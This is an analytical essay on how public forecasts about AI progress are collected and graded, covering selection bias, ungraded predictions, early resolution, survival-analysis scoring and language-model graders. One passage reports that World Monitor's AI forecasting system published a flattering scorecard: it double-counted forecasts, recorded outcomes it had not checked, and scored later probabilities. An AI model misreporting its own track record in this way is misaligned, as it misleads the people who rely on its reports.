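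Collectors also miss the dull predictions. Suppose an executive makes 20 checkable predictions in a year. Fifteen are cautious, and 12 of those come true. Five are startling, and one of those comes true. The real hit rate is 65%. A collector who records all five startling predictions but only five of the cautious ones, four of them correct, will report 50%. An admirer who remembers mainly the successes will report a rate that is too high.

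Repetition distorts the count as well. Musk expresses much the same belief in all three years of Taylor's material. In 2023 he thought AI was less than three years from being able to write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology. In 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single human the next year, and in 2025 he said superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". If AI clearly passes all these tests on the last day of 2026, Musk will have two misses and a hit for a single view of where AI was heading. Someone who restates a forecast every month could collect a dozen misses in a year from one mistake. Recording the forecast once, with the date and wording of each revision, would avoid this and show whether the deadline keeps moving.

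The 2025 collection lists both Anthropic's official expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027 and Amodei's own remark about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within two or three years. These are close to the same forecast, so a single unexpected development would make both right or both wrong.

### Should anyone score people who didn't ask for it?

Some people want to go beyond yearly lists and build a public site where anyone could look up everything an expert or executive had predicted. One version would combine records from forecasting platforms with claims from interviews, podcasts and posts, which users would submit and moderators would check. A reader of *2025 in AI predictions* suggested a script that would collect the casual predictions of about 100 prominent commentators and grade them automatically.

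The argument for collecting and scoring these statements is that the most influential people are mostly not on forecasting platforms. A politician who wonders how soon AI will replace programmers is more likely to have heard Amodei's prediction than the median forecast on Metaculus. Vague predictions are also currently the safest to make, because nobody can hold the speaker to them, whereas Amodei took a risk by naming a percentage and a date.

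In the post, Redwood Research also argued that Anthropic gains commercially when people believe AI is progressing fast, but that its plans for reducing catastrophic risk depend on the public trusting what it says about its models. Redwood was less troubled by Amodei's missed forecast than by his failure to admit plainly that he had missed. It asked Anthropic to publish, in an official document, the share of code written by AI and exactly how it measured that share. *When AI builds itself* partly does this, and warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

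In the same post, Redwood Research worries that grading Amodei will discourage other executives from saying anything specific. This is a serious objection, because executives can protect their records most easily by no longer making checkable claims. Redwood Research's remedy is to praise company leaders who make clear short-term predictions and admit when those predictions fail. Praise from a safety blog may not outweigh a week of mocking headlines, but a scoring site could do more by showing how many checkable claims each person had made, so that readers wouldn't mistake silence for a clean record.

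Critics of such sites also fear that readers would defer to a few highly rated people, who might be rating one another's opinions, instead of thinking about the arguments. A well-rated person could use that reputation to mislead people when it mattered most. The comparison is also unfair from the start if the organiser chooses people known for bold claims about AI, or critics the organiser dislikes. It would be better to pick names at random from a group such as everyone who had testified to a legislature about AI.

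It seems fair to score what the head of a large AI company says about its own products, provided that the record links to the full transcript and includes the speaker's reply. Scoring an anonymous account on X is harder to justify, though Taylor's list gives both the same weight. Few speakers have made enough distinct, dated predictions for a percentage score to mean much, so a site that ranked people would mostly be ranking them by luck. It could publish the individual cases instead.

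AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 well-known forecasts in September 2026. Five had been settled, with one hit and four misses. The ledger archives its evidence and keeps a dated history of each verdict. The misses include Amodei's forecast and Musk's from 2024, so adding the ledger's totals to Taylor's would count those two forecasts twice.

Another of the misses was graded on something other than what was claimed. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would "do better" than they did. AI Forecast Ledger grades this by whether demand for radiologists had fallen by about 2021, and cites a 17% rise in their number between 2014 and 2023. The rise shows that his advice was bad, but it doesn't measure how well the software performed, which is what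 he had predicted. The hit, a gold medal for AI at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, is credited to Yudkowsky because he bet on it against the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The bet shows only that he thought it more likely than Christiano did, so he could have given it a 20% chance and still been credited with a hit.

### Grading by language model

Collecting and grading remarks by hand is slow. Arb's work on the three science fiction writers took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tested whether language models could do two of the steps, finding predictions in a text and scoring them.

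Spicer tested language models on a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. GPT-4o was too erratic, extracting between six and 17 predictions from the same text, even on settings meant to make its output repeatable. OpenAI's o1 extracted between 12 and 17. In the run that Spicer reported, o1's list covered ten of Arb's 14, or 71%. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, which it probably left out because Spicer asked only for predictions about technology. The other two were about space, and he thinks it merged them with similar ones.

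The model gave seven of the ten matched predictions the same score as Arb, on a three-point scale of right, ambiguous and wrong. Ten cases are too few to measure agreement precisely. Agreement may also be lower on new material, because Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. A fairer test would adjust the instructions using one article and measure agreement on another.

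Spicer judged Brier scores unsuitable for texts like Asimov's because Asimov gave no probabilities. A model would have to make them up, and the resulting scores would look more precise than they are.

An extraction prompt posted on GitHub under the username jonnyspicer can remove hedges by design. The model must rewrite each forecast as a "clear, declarative statement" and, if the text gives no date, choose a reasonable year. The output can contain only the statement and the year, and the prompt includes an added "confidence" field as an example of an invalid answer. A model that followed these instructions would turn the "may" in Amodei's remark about the next 12 months into a flat claim about 2026. Adding two fields, one for the original sentence and one for any words expressing doubt, would fix most of this problem.

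In another trial, Spicer gave Kokotajlo's 2021 essay to a smaller OpenAI model, o3-mini. He had found 33 predictions himself by then. The model listed 29, of which he accepted 23. It merged separate claims, skipped whole passages and invented deadlines, such as 2030 for a claim about China and Taiwan.

The model was worse at grading. On a correctness scale from 0 to 2, its marks for the 2022 and 2023 predictions differed from Spicer's by 0.75 on average. Giving every prediction full marks would have reduced the average difference to about 0.47, judging by his published totals. The model lacked some of the facts because it had no web search and its training data stopped in October 2023. It also graded a prediction for 2030, which the missing facts don't explain. Spicer hoped that a system with search could cut the difference to about 0.2.

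Newer models can search, but their verdicts still depend on how the question describes the forecast. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how the forecast by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had turned out, and Claude gave him an F. Claude estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code, and 20–25% of the code that reached users. The article described the forecast as covering "all code", and Claude graded that version. If the reporter had asked about code merged at Anthropic, the verdict would still have been a miss, but not "wildly off the mark".

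AI Forecast Ledger has two models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check its verdicts blind. This should catch careless errors. But both models agreed with the "missed" verdict on Hinton's forecast, and their agreement about radiologist numbers can't reveal that the rubric measures the wrong thing. Grok is also an odd choice because the list includes Musk, whose company makes it.

Automatic grading can also fail in ways no reader could detect. World Monitor, a service whose AI system makes geopolitical and economic forecasts, published a scorecard in July 2026. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, the service's founder, Habib (2026), reported a Brier score of 0.202 on 32 forecasts, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The system had annulled another 92 forecasts, 74% of those it had closed, because their terms were too vague to judge.

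In October an audit found that the system had recorded some outcomes without checking the data that determined them. It had also counted some forecasts more than once and scored others using a later probability instead of the first published one, which usually improves a forecaster's score. Habib added a notice that the figures were unreliable and left the original post up.

The July table showed that only about five of the 32 events had happened, so someone who said 16% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.13, much better than the system's published 0.202. But the table gave no sign of the errors that the audit found. Its rows imply a score of about 0.21, close to the published one, so checking the arithmetic would have reassured a careful reader. Finding the errors required checking the individual forecasts against what had happened.

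## What ungraded forecasts do to a record

A hit rate describes only graded forecasts, and the ungraded ones can far outnumber them. In May 2026 the AI Prophecy Index, a website that checks public predictions about AI, tracked 56 predictions by independent researcher Carl Shulman, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Ajeya Cotra. The site calculates its hit rate by dividing confirmed predictions by the total of confirmed and incorrect ones, so predictions without a verdict don't affect it.

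### Ten confirmed, none incorrect, 44 unscored

One of the 56 predictions was for 2024 and one for 2025. The other 54 had these verdicts:

| Year listed | Predictions | Confirmed | Incorrect | Unscored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 2027 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2028 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 2030 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| 2032 to 2036 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **All** | **54** | **10** | **0** | **44** |

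The hit rate for these predictions is 100%. The graded share, the fraction of known forecasts that were graded, is 19%.

A simple calculation shows how little such a record establishes. Suppose a forecaster has made N known forecasts, of which m have grades and k are hits. Once all N have grades, the hit rate must lie between

k/N and (k + N − m)/N

The lower figure assumes that every ungraded forecast fails, and the upper one that every ungraded forecast succeeds. The distance between them is the ungraded share. The table applies this to the Index and to two of the self-graders. (Brooks's disputed date about Waymo counts against him here.)

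| Record | Known forecasts | Graded | Hits | Hit rate | Graded share | Range once all have grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Prophecy Index, 2026 onwards | 54 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 19% | 19–100% |
| Rodney Brooks | 53 | 34 | 29 | 85% | 64% | 55–91% |
| State of AI Report | 78 | 69 | 33 | 48% | 88% | 42–54% |

The Index has the highest hit rate but is the least informative record, because 44 of its predictions are unscored. If fewer than 16 of those come true, its final hit rate will be lower than the State of AI Report's current 48%.

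The bounds also depend on the existing grades being correct, and several of the ten are doubtful. One prediction was that somebody would build a $100 billion training cluster by about 2028. The AI Prophecy Index confirmed it because the Stargate project had spent more than $100 billion in total, but the prediction was about a single cluster, and the Index added that it was still unclear whether any would reach that size. The Index also confirmed a prediction that large technology companies would have $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026, but it did so by adding up the entire revenue of three cloud businesses. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, put the best comparable figure at $60 billion. Marking both predictions as incorrect would lower the hit rate to 80% and the range to 15–96%. Two more of the ten could hardly have failed. One was that AI "could" design dangerous pathogens,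 and the other described what AI companies had not yet promised to do.

The Index can confirm a prediction early, but it usually has to wait before calling one incorrect. Six of the ten confirmed predictions were for 2027 or later. The prediction that data centres would use about 20% of US electricity by 2028 stayed unscored, although the site's estimates put the current share at around 4% and the target date at 2030. Leaving it unscored is reasonable because 2028 hasn't arrived, but if a site counts successes early and waits to count failures, its hit rate will start high and fall.

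### What is "on track" worth?

Some trackers deal with unfinished predictions by giving them interim grades. Aschenbrenner's best-known predictions come from *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that he published in June 2024. He expected AGI by 2027, followed by an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Two years later, Edison (2026), in a scorecard also titled *Situational Awareness*, gave verdicts on eight of his predictions:

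| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outpaces college graduates by 2025 or 2026; computing power and algorithms keep improving at the pace he described; investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars |
| Wrong | Open-source AI fades, and secret algorithms give the United States a lasting lead |
| Open | AGI by 2027; a formal US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Pending | An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029; superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s |

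Edison uses "open" for predictions with mixed evidence and "pending" for those with none yet, but the three "on track" predictions are unsettled too. The scale has no grade for a prediction that has come true. A reader who counts "on track" as a hit could report three hits out of four, or 75%. Across all eight predictions, the hit rate would then be between 38% and 88%, depending on how the four open or pending ones turn out. If "on track" isn't a hit, the record has no hits, one miss and seven unsettled predictions, and the range is 0% to 88%.

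The value of "on track" depends on how often predictions that eventually fail look fine at the same stage. Suppose a prediction starts with a 50% chance, and predictions that will come true look on track 90% of the time. If those that will fail look on track 60% of the time, the verdict raises the chance to only 60%:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

If only 20% of the eventual failures look on track, the chance rises to 82%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI predictions. Predictions about investment are probably closer to the second case, because companies commit to buildings and chips years ahead. A prediction that needs a breakthrough in its final year can look on track until the deadline.

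An interim grade can also use the wrong measure. Edison rated the prediction about college graduates as on track partly because AI systems scored about 83% on a benchmark of knowledge work. But Edison would change the verdict to "wrong" if, by the end of 2026, AI still couldn't do most representative entry-level tasks from start to finish without a person fixing the output. The benchmark score doesn't settle whether AI can do that. The AI Prophecy Index had already confirmed the same prediction based on other test scores.

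Edison's verdict of "wrong" isn't final either. A reader argued that the best open-source models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed in the leading companies' advantage. Edison defended the verdict but admitted that the margin was not huge. The prediction would go back to "open" if the gap of three to six months grew to more than about 18 months and stayed there for two model generations. Writing such conditions down in advance is good practice because it lets readers check later whether the grader kept to them.

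The three scorecards also aren't independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Edison drew on Harris's evaluation, Claude did much of the research for both, and the Index describes its own assessments as AI-assisted.

### Why forecasts go ungraded

A missing grade can have several causes, and they distort a record in different ways:

| Cause | Example | Likely effect |
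|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | Most of the Index's predictions for 2030 | Claims that something will happen can succeed early but not fail early, so optimists look too good |
| Too vague | AI companies' evaluations will become "unreliable" | Bold claims escape a "wrong" |
| Unverifiable | Chinese spies will obtain key American AI secrets | Favours whichever outcome would leave public evidence |
| Annulled | AI Digest's question on persuasion, after OpenAI dropped that risk category | Removes cases in which the world changed unexpectedly |
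| Forgotten | Overdue AI questions on Metaculus | Probably removes more failures than successes, since successes make news |
| Deleted | A post that its author took down after the deadline | Removes mostly misses |
| Never published | A private guess that its author mentions only if it comes true | Removes mostly misses and leaves no trace |

Only the first of these will go away with time. It accounts for most of the gap in the existential risk tournament, where 38 of 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The last two are the most harmful, because they remove forecasts from N as well as from m. A person who deletes every miss will have a hit rate of 100%, and the graded share won't show that anything is missing.

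Vagueness also changes which subjects a record covers. Edison acknowledges that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard covers numerical predictions more fully than strategic claims that may matter more. Readers therefore learn more about Aschenbrenner's spending forecasts than about his view of how governments would behave.

Unresolved questions can undermine a careful analysis. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found that 11 of 41 predicted developments (27%) had happened, but up to 40 overdue AI questions had not yet been resolved. If all 40 were yes-or-no questions of the same kind, the share including them could have been from 14% to 63%. Dillon's tentative conclusion that forecasters expected too much progress would hold at 14% but not at 63%.

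### Fifteen hits and no misses

Early resolution can make a good forecaster look terrible. Suppose that 100 unrelated claims each say something will happen by the end of 2030. Each has a 30% chance of coming true, spread evenly over the period. One forecaster correctly gives every claim 30%, and another gives every claim 90%. On average, their records will look like this:

| | Halfway | After the deadline |
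|---|---|---|
| Came true | 15 | 30 |
| Failed | 0 | 70 |
| Share of settled claims that came true | 100% | 30% |
| Brier score for saying 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier score for saying 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |

At the halfway point, every claim with a known outcome has come true, so a forecast of 30% looks far too cautious and one of 90% looks excellent. More claims come true until the last day, when the remaining 70 fail at once. A sceptic who predicted that none of these things would happen by 2030 has 15 misses and no hits at halfway, although 70 of the sceptic's 100 predictions will turn out to be right.

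*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* reproduces the effect with 100,000 simulated events and a forecaster who knows every event's exact probability. At each check before the final deadline, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. On Metaculus, the 35 questions that resolved ahead of schedule raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points, although they made up only 1.7% of the sample. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

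The same paper describes a case with a much longer wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck an area where the Survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. Judged by the earthquakes so far, the forecasts look too low, but nobody can know until 2038 how many areas went the full 30 years without a large earthquake.

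Dillon found a way around the problem for AI. Metaculus had 41 questions about when something would happen, and seven had resolved by mid-2021. Six of those seven events came earlier than forecast, and five came before the date by which the community had given them a 25% chance. Taken alone, they suggest that AI was progressing much faster than forecasters expected. Dillon then looked at all 41 questions and asked how likely each event had been to happen by the day of the analysis:

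| Forecast chance of happening by then | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

If we take the middle of each range, about seven of the 11 likelier events should have happened, but only four had. The result is no longer surprising, and if anything forecasters expected too much to happen. The evidence is weak, however, because there were few questions and, according to comments on the site, one of the likelier events may have happened without anyone resolving the question. Three of the other 30 events happened, which is hard to interpret because "under 25%" could mean 20% or almost zero.

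Early resolution also spoils tests in which researchers give AI systems old questions to see how well they forecast. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visitor from 2035 asking whether we will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be graded until 2040. The answer could be inferred this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another.

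### When an early event pays sooner

The possibility of early resolution can also change what people forecast. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) point out in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that forecasters get their points early if an event happens early, but must wait until the deadline if it never happens. Forecasters who prefer to get points sooner will therefore care more about scoring well if the event happens early, which gives them a reason to exaggerate its probability.

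Let p be the forecaster's real probability that the event will happen by the deadline, and e the part of that probability that belongs to an early date. If an early reward is worth 1 + r times as much as a late one, the best forecast under the Brier score is

(p + er) / (1 + er)

When r is zero, the best forecast is p, because the Brier score is proper. But if p is 30%, e is 15% and early points count for 50% more, the best forecast is about 35%. By the same reasoning, the best forecast is below p for a question that can only fail early, such as whether someone will stay in office until the end of the year.

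Hoga and Lehmann looked for this pattern in Metaculus forecasts. They compared 775 questions with fixed dates, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. To avoid the bias from early resolution, they used only questions whose deadlines had passed. Events forecast at 25% happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% on the others. The gap remained when they balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters' results on the two kinds of question.

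The pattern fits their theory but may have another cause. A person who sincerely underestimates how often nothing happens would make the same error, and only on questions that don't require something to happen. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* also reports a strong tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes", which seemed to be greater for longer-range forecasts.

Early-resolution bias can mask forecasts that are too high, whatever the cause. A half-finished record contains too many successes, so these forecasts can look about right.

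### Ten correct calls in a row

Selective publication can produce an impressive record without any skill. Suppose 1,024 people each make ten yes-or-no predictions about AI by tossing coins. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one person will. If that person publishes the predictions afterwards and the others don't publish theirs, the public sees only the perfect record.

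When many people make forecasts, some can look skilled by chance. Readers would normally allow for this with a Bonferroni correction, but here nobody knows how many forecasters to correct for, because the unsuccessful ones left no record.

One person can create the same illusion by posting a different combination of answers from each of 1,024 anonymous accounts, then deleting every account but the winning one. A milder version requires no planning. Someone who makes 20 private guesses, gets ten right and later mentions only those ten will seem to have a perfect record, and may sincerely remember it that way. Habib calls it "the oldest trick in forecasting" to show off the hits and let the misses pass unmentioned.

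The best test of such a record, as with a contest winner's, is how well the forecaster's new predictions turn out. Only predictions made after the record attracted attention should count, because the earlier ones are why people noticed it.

Highlighting successes is fine if readers can also see the overall record. The State of AI Report devotes a page to its best calls, but the same page also gives its full totals, including misses.

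### Keeping the whole list

Forecasters can guard against selective publication by registering their forecasts in advance, with dates, somewhere they can't edit or delete them. A forecaster who wants to keep the text private for now can publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. But neither method stops someone from registering 1,024 different lists and revealing one, so forecasters also have to register under their own names and say which list is the complete one. Registration also doesn't make a vague forecast such as "AI will transform medicine" any easier to grade.

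Graders can remove the bias from early resolution by grading every forecast due by a certain date and ignoring later ones, even if their outcomes are known. The State of AI Report already does this with its yearly batches. Paleka and colleagues recommend an equivalent rule for test questions, keeping only those for which every possible answer could have been verified by now.

Grading only forecasts whose deadlines have passed excludes little when most deadlines are short, as on Metaculus. Applied to the Index in May 2026, the same rule would have left only two of the 56 predictions to grade. It also forces graders to ignore evidence that arrives before a deadline. For example, OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem couldn't count towards the expert panel's score on its 2040 question for another 14 years.

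Reporting the graded share is the easiest remedy and would have exposed the problem with the Index's 100% at once, but the share is easy to manipulate. Someone with 50 vague predictions about the 2030s could add 50 safe ones about next month, and would soon have a graded share of 50% and a hit rate close to 100%. Reporting the share separately for short-term and long-term forecasts would reveal this. The grader also has to decide what counts as a forecast. One of the Index's unscored entries is a calculation of how much mental work the Earth's energy supply could support if computers were as efficient as brains. Dropping entries like that would raise the graded share even if the grader scored no more forecasts.

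### Borrowing from medicine

When a forecast is still open, the grader knows that the predicted event hasn't happened yet. Medical researchers have similar partial information about a patient who is still alive five years into a survival study. They don't know how long the patient will survive, but they know it is more than five years. Statisticians call such cases *censored*, and survival analysis is a set of methods that lets researchers use them without waiting for every patient to die.

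*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) gives a version of the log score that can grade a forecast of when an event will happen, even if it hasn't happened yet. If the event has happened, the penalty depends on the probability the forecaster gave to it happening when it did. If it hasn't, the penalty depends on the probability the forecaster gave to it not happening by now.

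To apply this to the 100 claims, suppose the period lasts ten years. The first forecaster's 30% is then 3% a year, and the second's 90% is 9% a year. After five years, the first forecaster's penalty is −ln 0.03, or 3.51, for each of the 15 events that have happened and −ln 0.85, or 0.16, for each of the 85 open claims. The second's penalties are −ln 0.09, or 2.41, and −ln 0.55, or 0.60.

| Log score at halfway | Said 30% | Said 90% |
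|---|---|---|
| Settled claims only, ignoring timing | 1.20 | 0.11 |
| All 100 claims, by the survival method | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The survival method correctly puts the first forecaster ahead halfway through, without waiting for a single claim to fail.

Statisticians don't fully agree about when such scores are proper. The 2021 paper proves that the log version is proper and that several popular alternatives are not. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) finds that both the log version and a survival version of the Brier score can become improper if the study ends early or some of the events never happen. Both conditions are likely for AI milestones. The error in the Brier version favours forecasts that place events too early, so it would give people who expect fast progress better scores than they deserve.

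*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) proposes a more general approach, in which the grader converts the forecast into one about what could have been observed by the grading date, then applies an ordinary proper score. In the example, "30% by the end of 2030" becomes "15% by now" and gets a Brier score of 0.13, while the bolder forecaster's "45% by now" gets 0.22. Dillon's check of the 41 date questions followed the same logic. The proof requires the grading date to be independent of the outcomes, so a scorecard published the week after a breakthrough would violate this condition.

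A bigger difficulty is that most public forecasters don't say how their probability is spread over time. A grader who assumes an even spread will misjudge anyone who expects AI progress to accelerate. Someone who says 30% by 2030 may think there is only a 5% chance in the first half of the period. If 15 out of 100 such forecasts came true in that half, they would match an even spread, but the forecaster would have seriously underestimated the chance of early success. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* recommends collecting a probability for each year from the start. This is easy to do in a survey, but a grader can't do it for a remark someone has already made on a podcast.

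### Skipped questions and stepping stones

In a tournament, people can also protect their scores by skipping the questions they find hard. Suppose a forecaster answers 40 of 100 questions and averages 0.10 on the Brier score, while a rival answers all 100 and averages 0.14. If the organisers give the first forecaster the crowd's average score of 0.20 on the 60 skipped questions, their overall score is 0.16, which is worse than the rival's 0.14.

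Filling the gaps this way treats a skipped question as no better or worse than an average forecast. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones. A statistical model that included people's choices of which questions to answer could therefore estimate their ability better than one that used only their forecasts. But people may also skip a question because they lack time or know nothing about it, and a heavy penalty for skipping would encourage guessing. The method also needs a fixed list of questions, and an interview with a chief executive doesn't provide one, so there is no way to tell which questions the executive skipped.

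Organisers can handle distant events by asking nearer-term questions on which people with different long-range views disagree. Suppose those who expect AI to transform the economy by 2040 give an 80% chance to some result in 2028, and sceptics give it 30%. If it happens, the odds in favour of the first view should rise by a factor of 80/30, or about 2.7. Five such unrelated results would multiply the odds by about 135. If instead both sides expect the result, at 95% and 85%, five successes would multiply the odds by only about 1.7. A benchmark that everyone expects to rise therefore does little to settle the argument, even if it is easy to grade.

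Good linking questions are scarce, and related results provide less evidence than this arithmetic suggests. The link is also a forecast, and nobody can check it until the distant event happens or doesn't. If both sides have misunderstood what the 2028 result means, they will update confidently in the wrong direction.

### Grade now or wait?

One argument for waiting until the deadline is that interim verdicts change so much. In March 2026, Harris wrote that AGI by 2027 had looked implausible six months earlier but had become more credible after jumps in software engineering. Around May, the AI Prophecy Index noted that 2027 was no longer the median expert view, partly because the *AI 2027* forecasters had moved their estimates to around 2030. By November they thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Aschenbrenner's prediction stayed the same throughout.

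Harris's revenue prediction shows how a few months can matter. He first called it his clearest miss, then softened the wording after a reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, wasn't so bad. By July the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion. The prediction therefore came true almost exactly on time if several companies' revenue can count together, as the Index assumed, but the combined figure isn't enough if one company had to earn it all.

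The case for counting partial evidence now is that people have to act before the deadlines. A government deciding in 2027 how to prepare for AI can't wait until 2040 to find out whose forecasts were sound. Waiting for every deadline would also let anyone who made only distant predictions avoid being graded until then. The AI Futures Project compared its scenario with events after less than a year and found specific errors it could correct straight away, such as an overestimate of how much AI was already speeding up research.

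Some long-range forecasts have already proved wrong. AI systems have passed the expert panel's typical forecast for the best FrontierMath score by 2030, and a record score can't fall. A grader can call that forecast too low now, but shouldn't average it with the panel's other errors until any overestimates for 2030 can be graded too.

Both positions are partly right. A forecast of "AGI by 2027" should not be graded until the deadline, but anything the forecaster predicted for earlier years can be graded as it falls due. If a forecaster says "30% by 2030, including 5% by the end of 2027," the 5% can be graded in January 2028. If the forecaster says only "30% by 2030," a critic would have to make up a figure for 2027 and would be grading that figure instead of the forecast.

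A prediction with a clear date may still lack a clear test. Edison will mark the prediction of AGI by 2027 wrong on 1 January 2028 unless AI has demonstrably automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering. Edison promised to define "meaningful" before then and asked readers to suggest how. The later people write the definition, the more they will know about whether it makes the prediction right or wrong.
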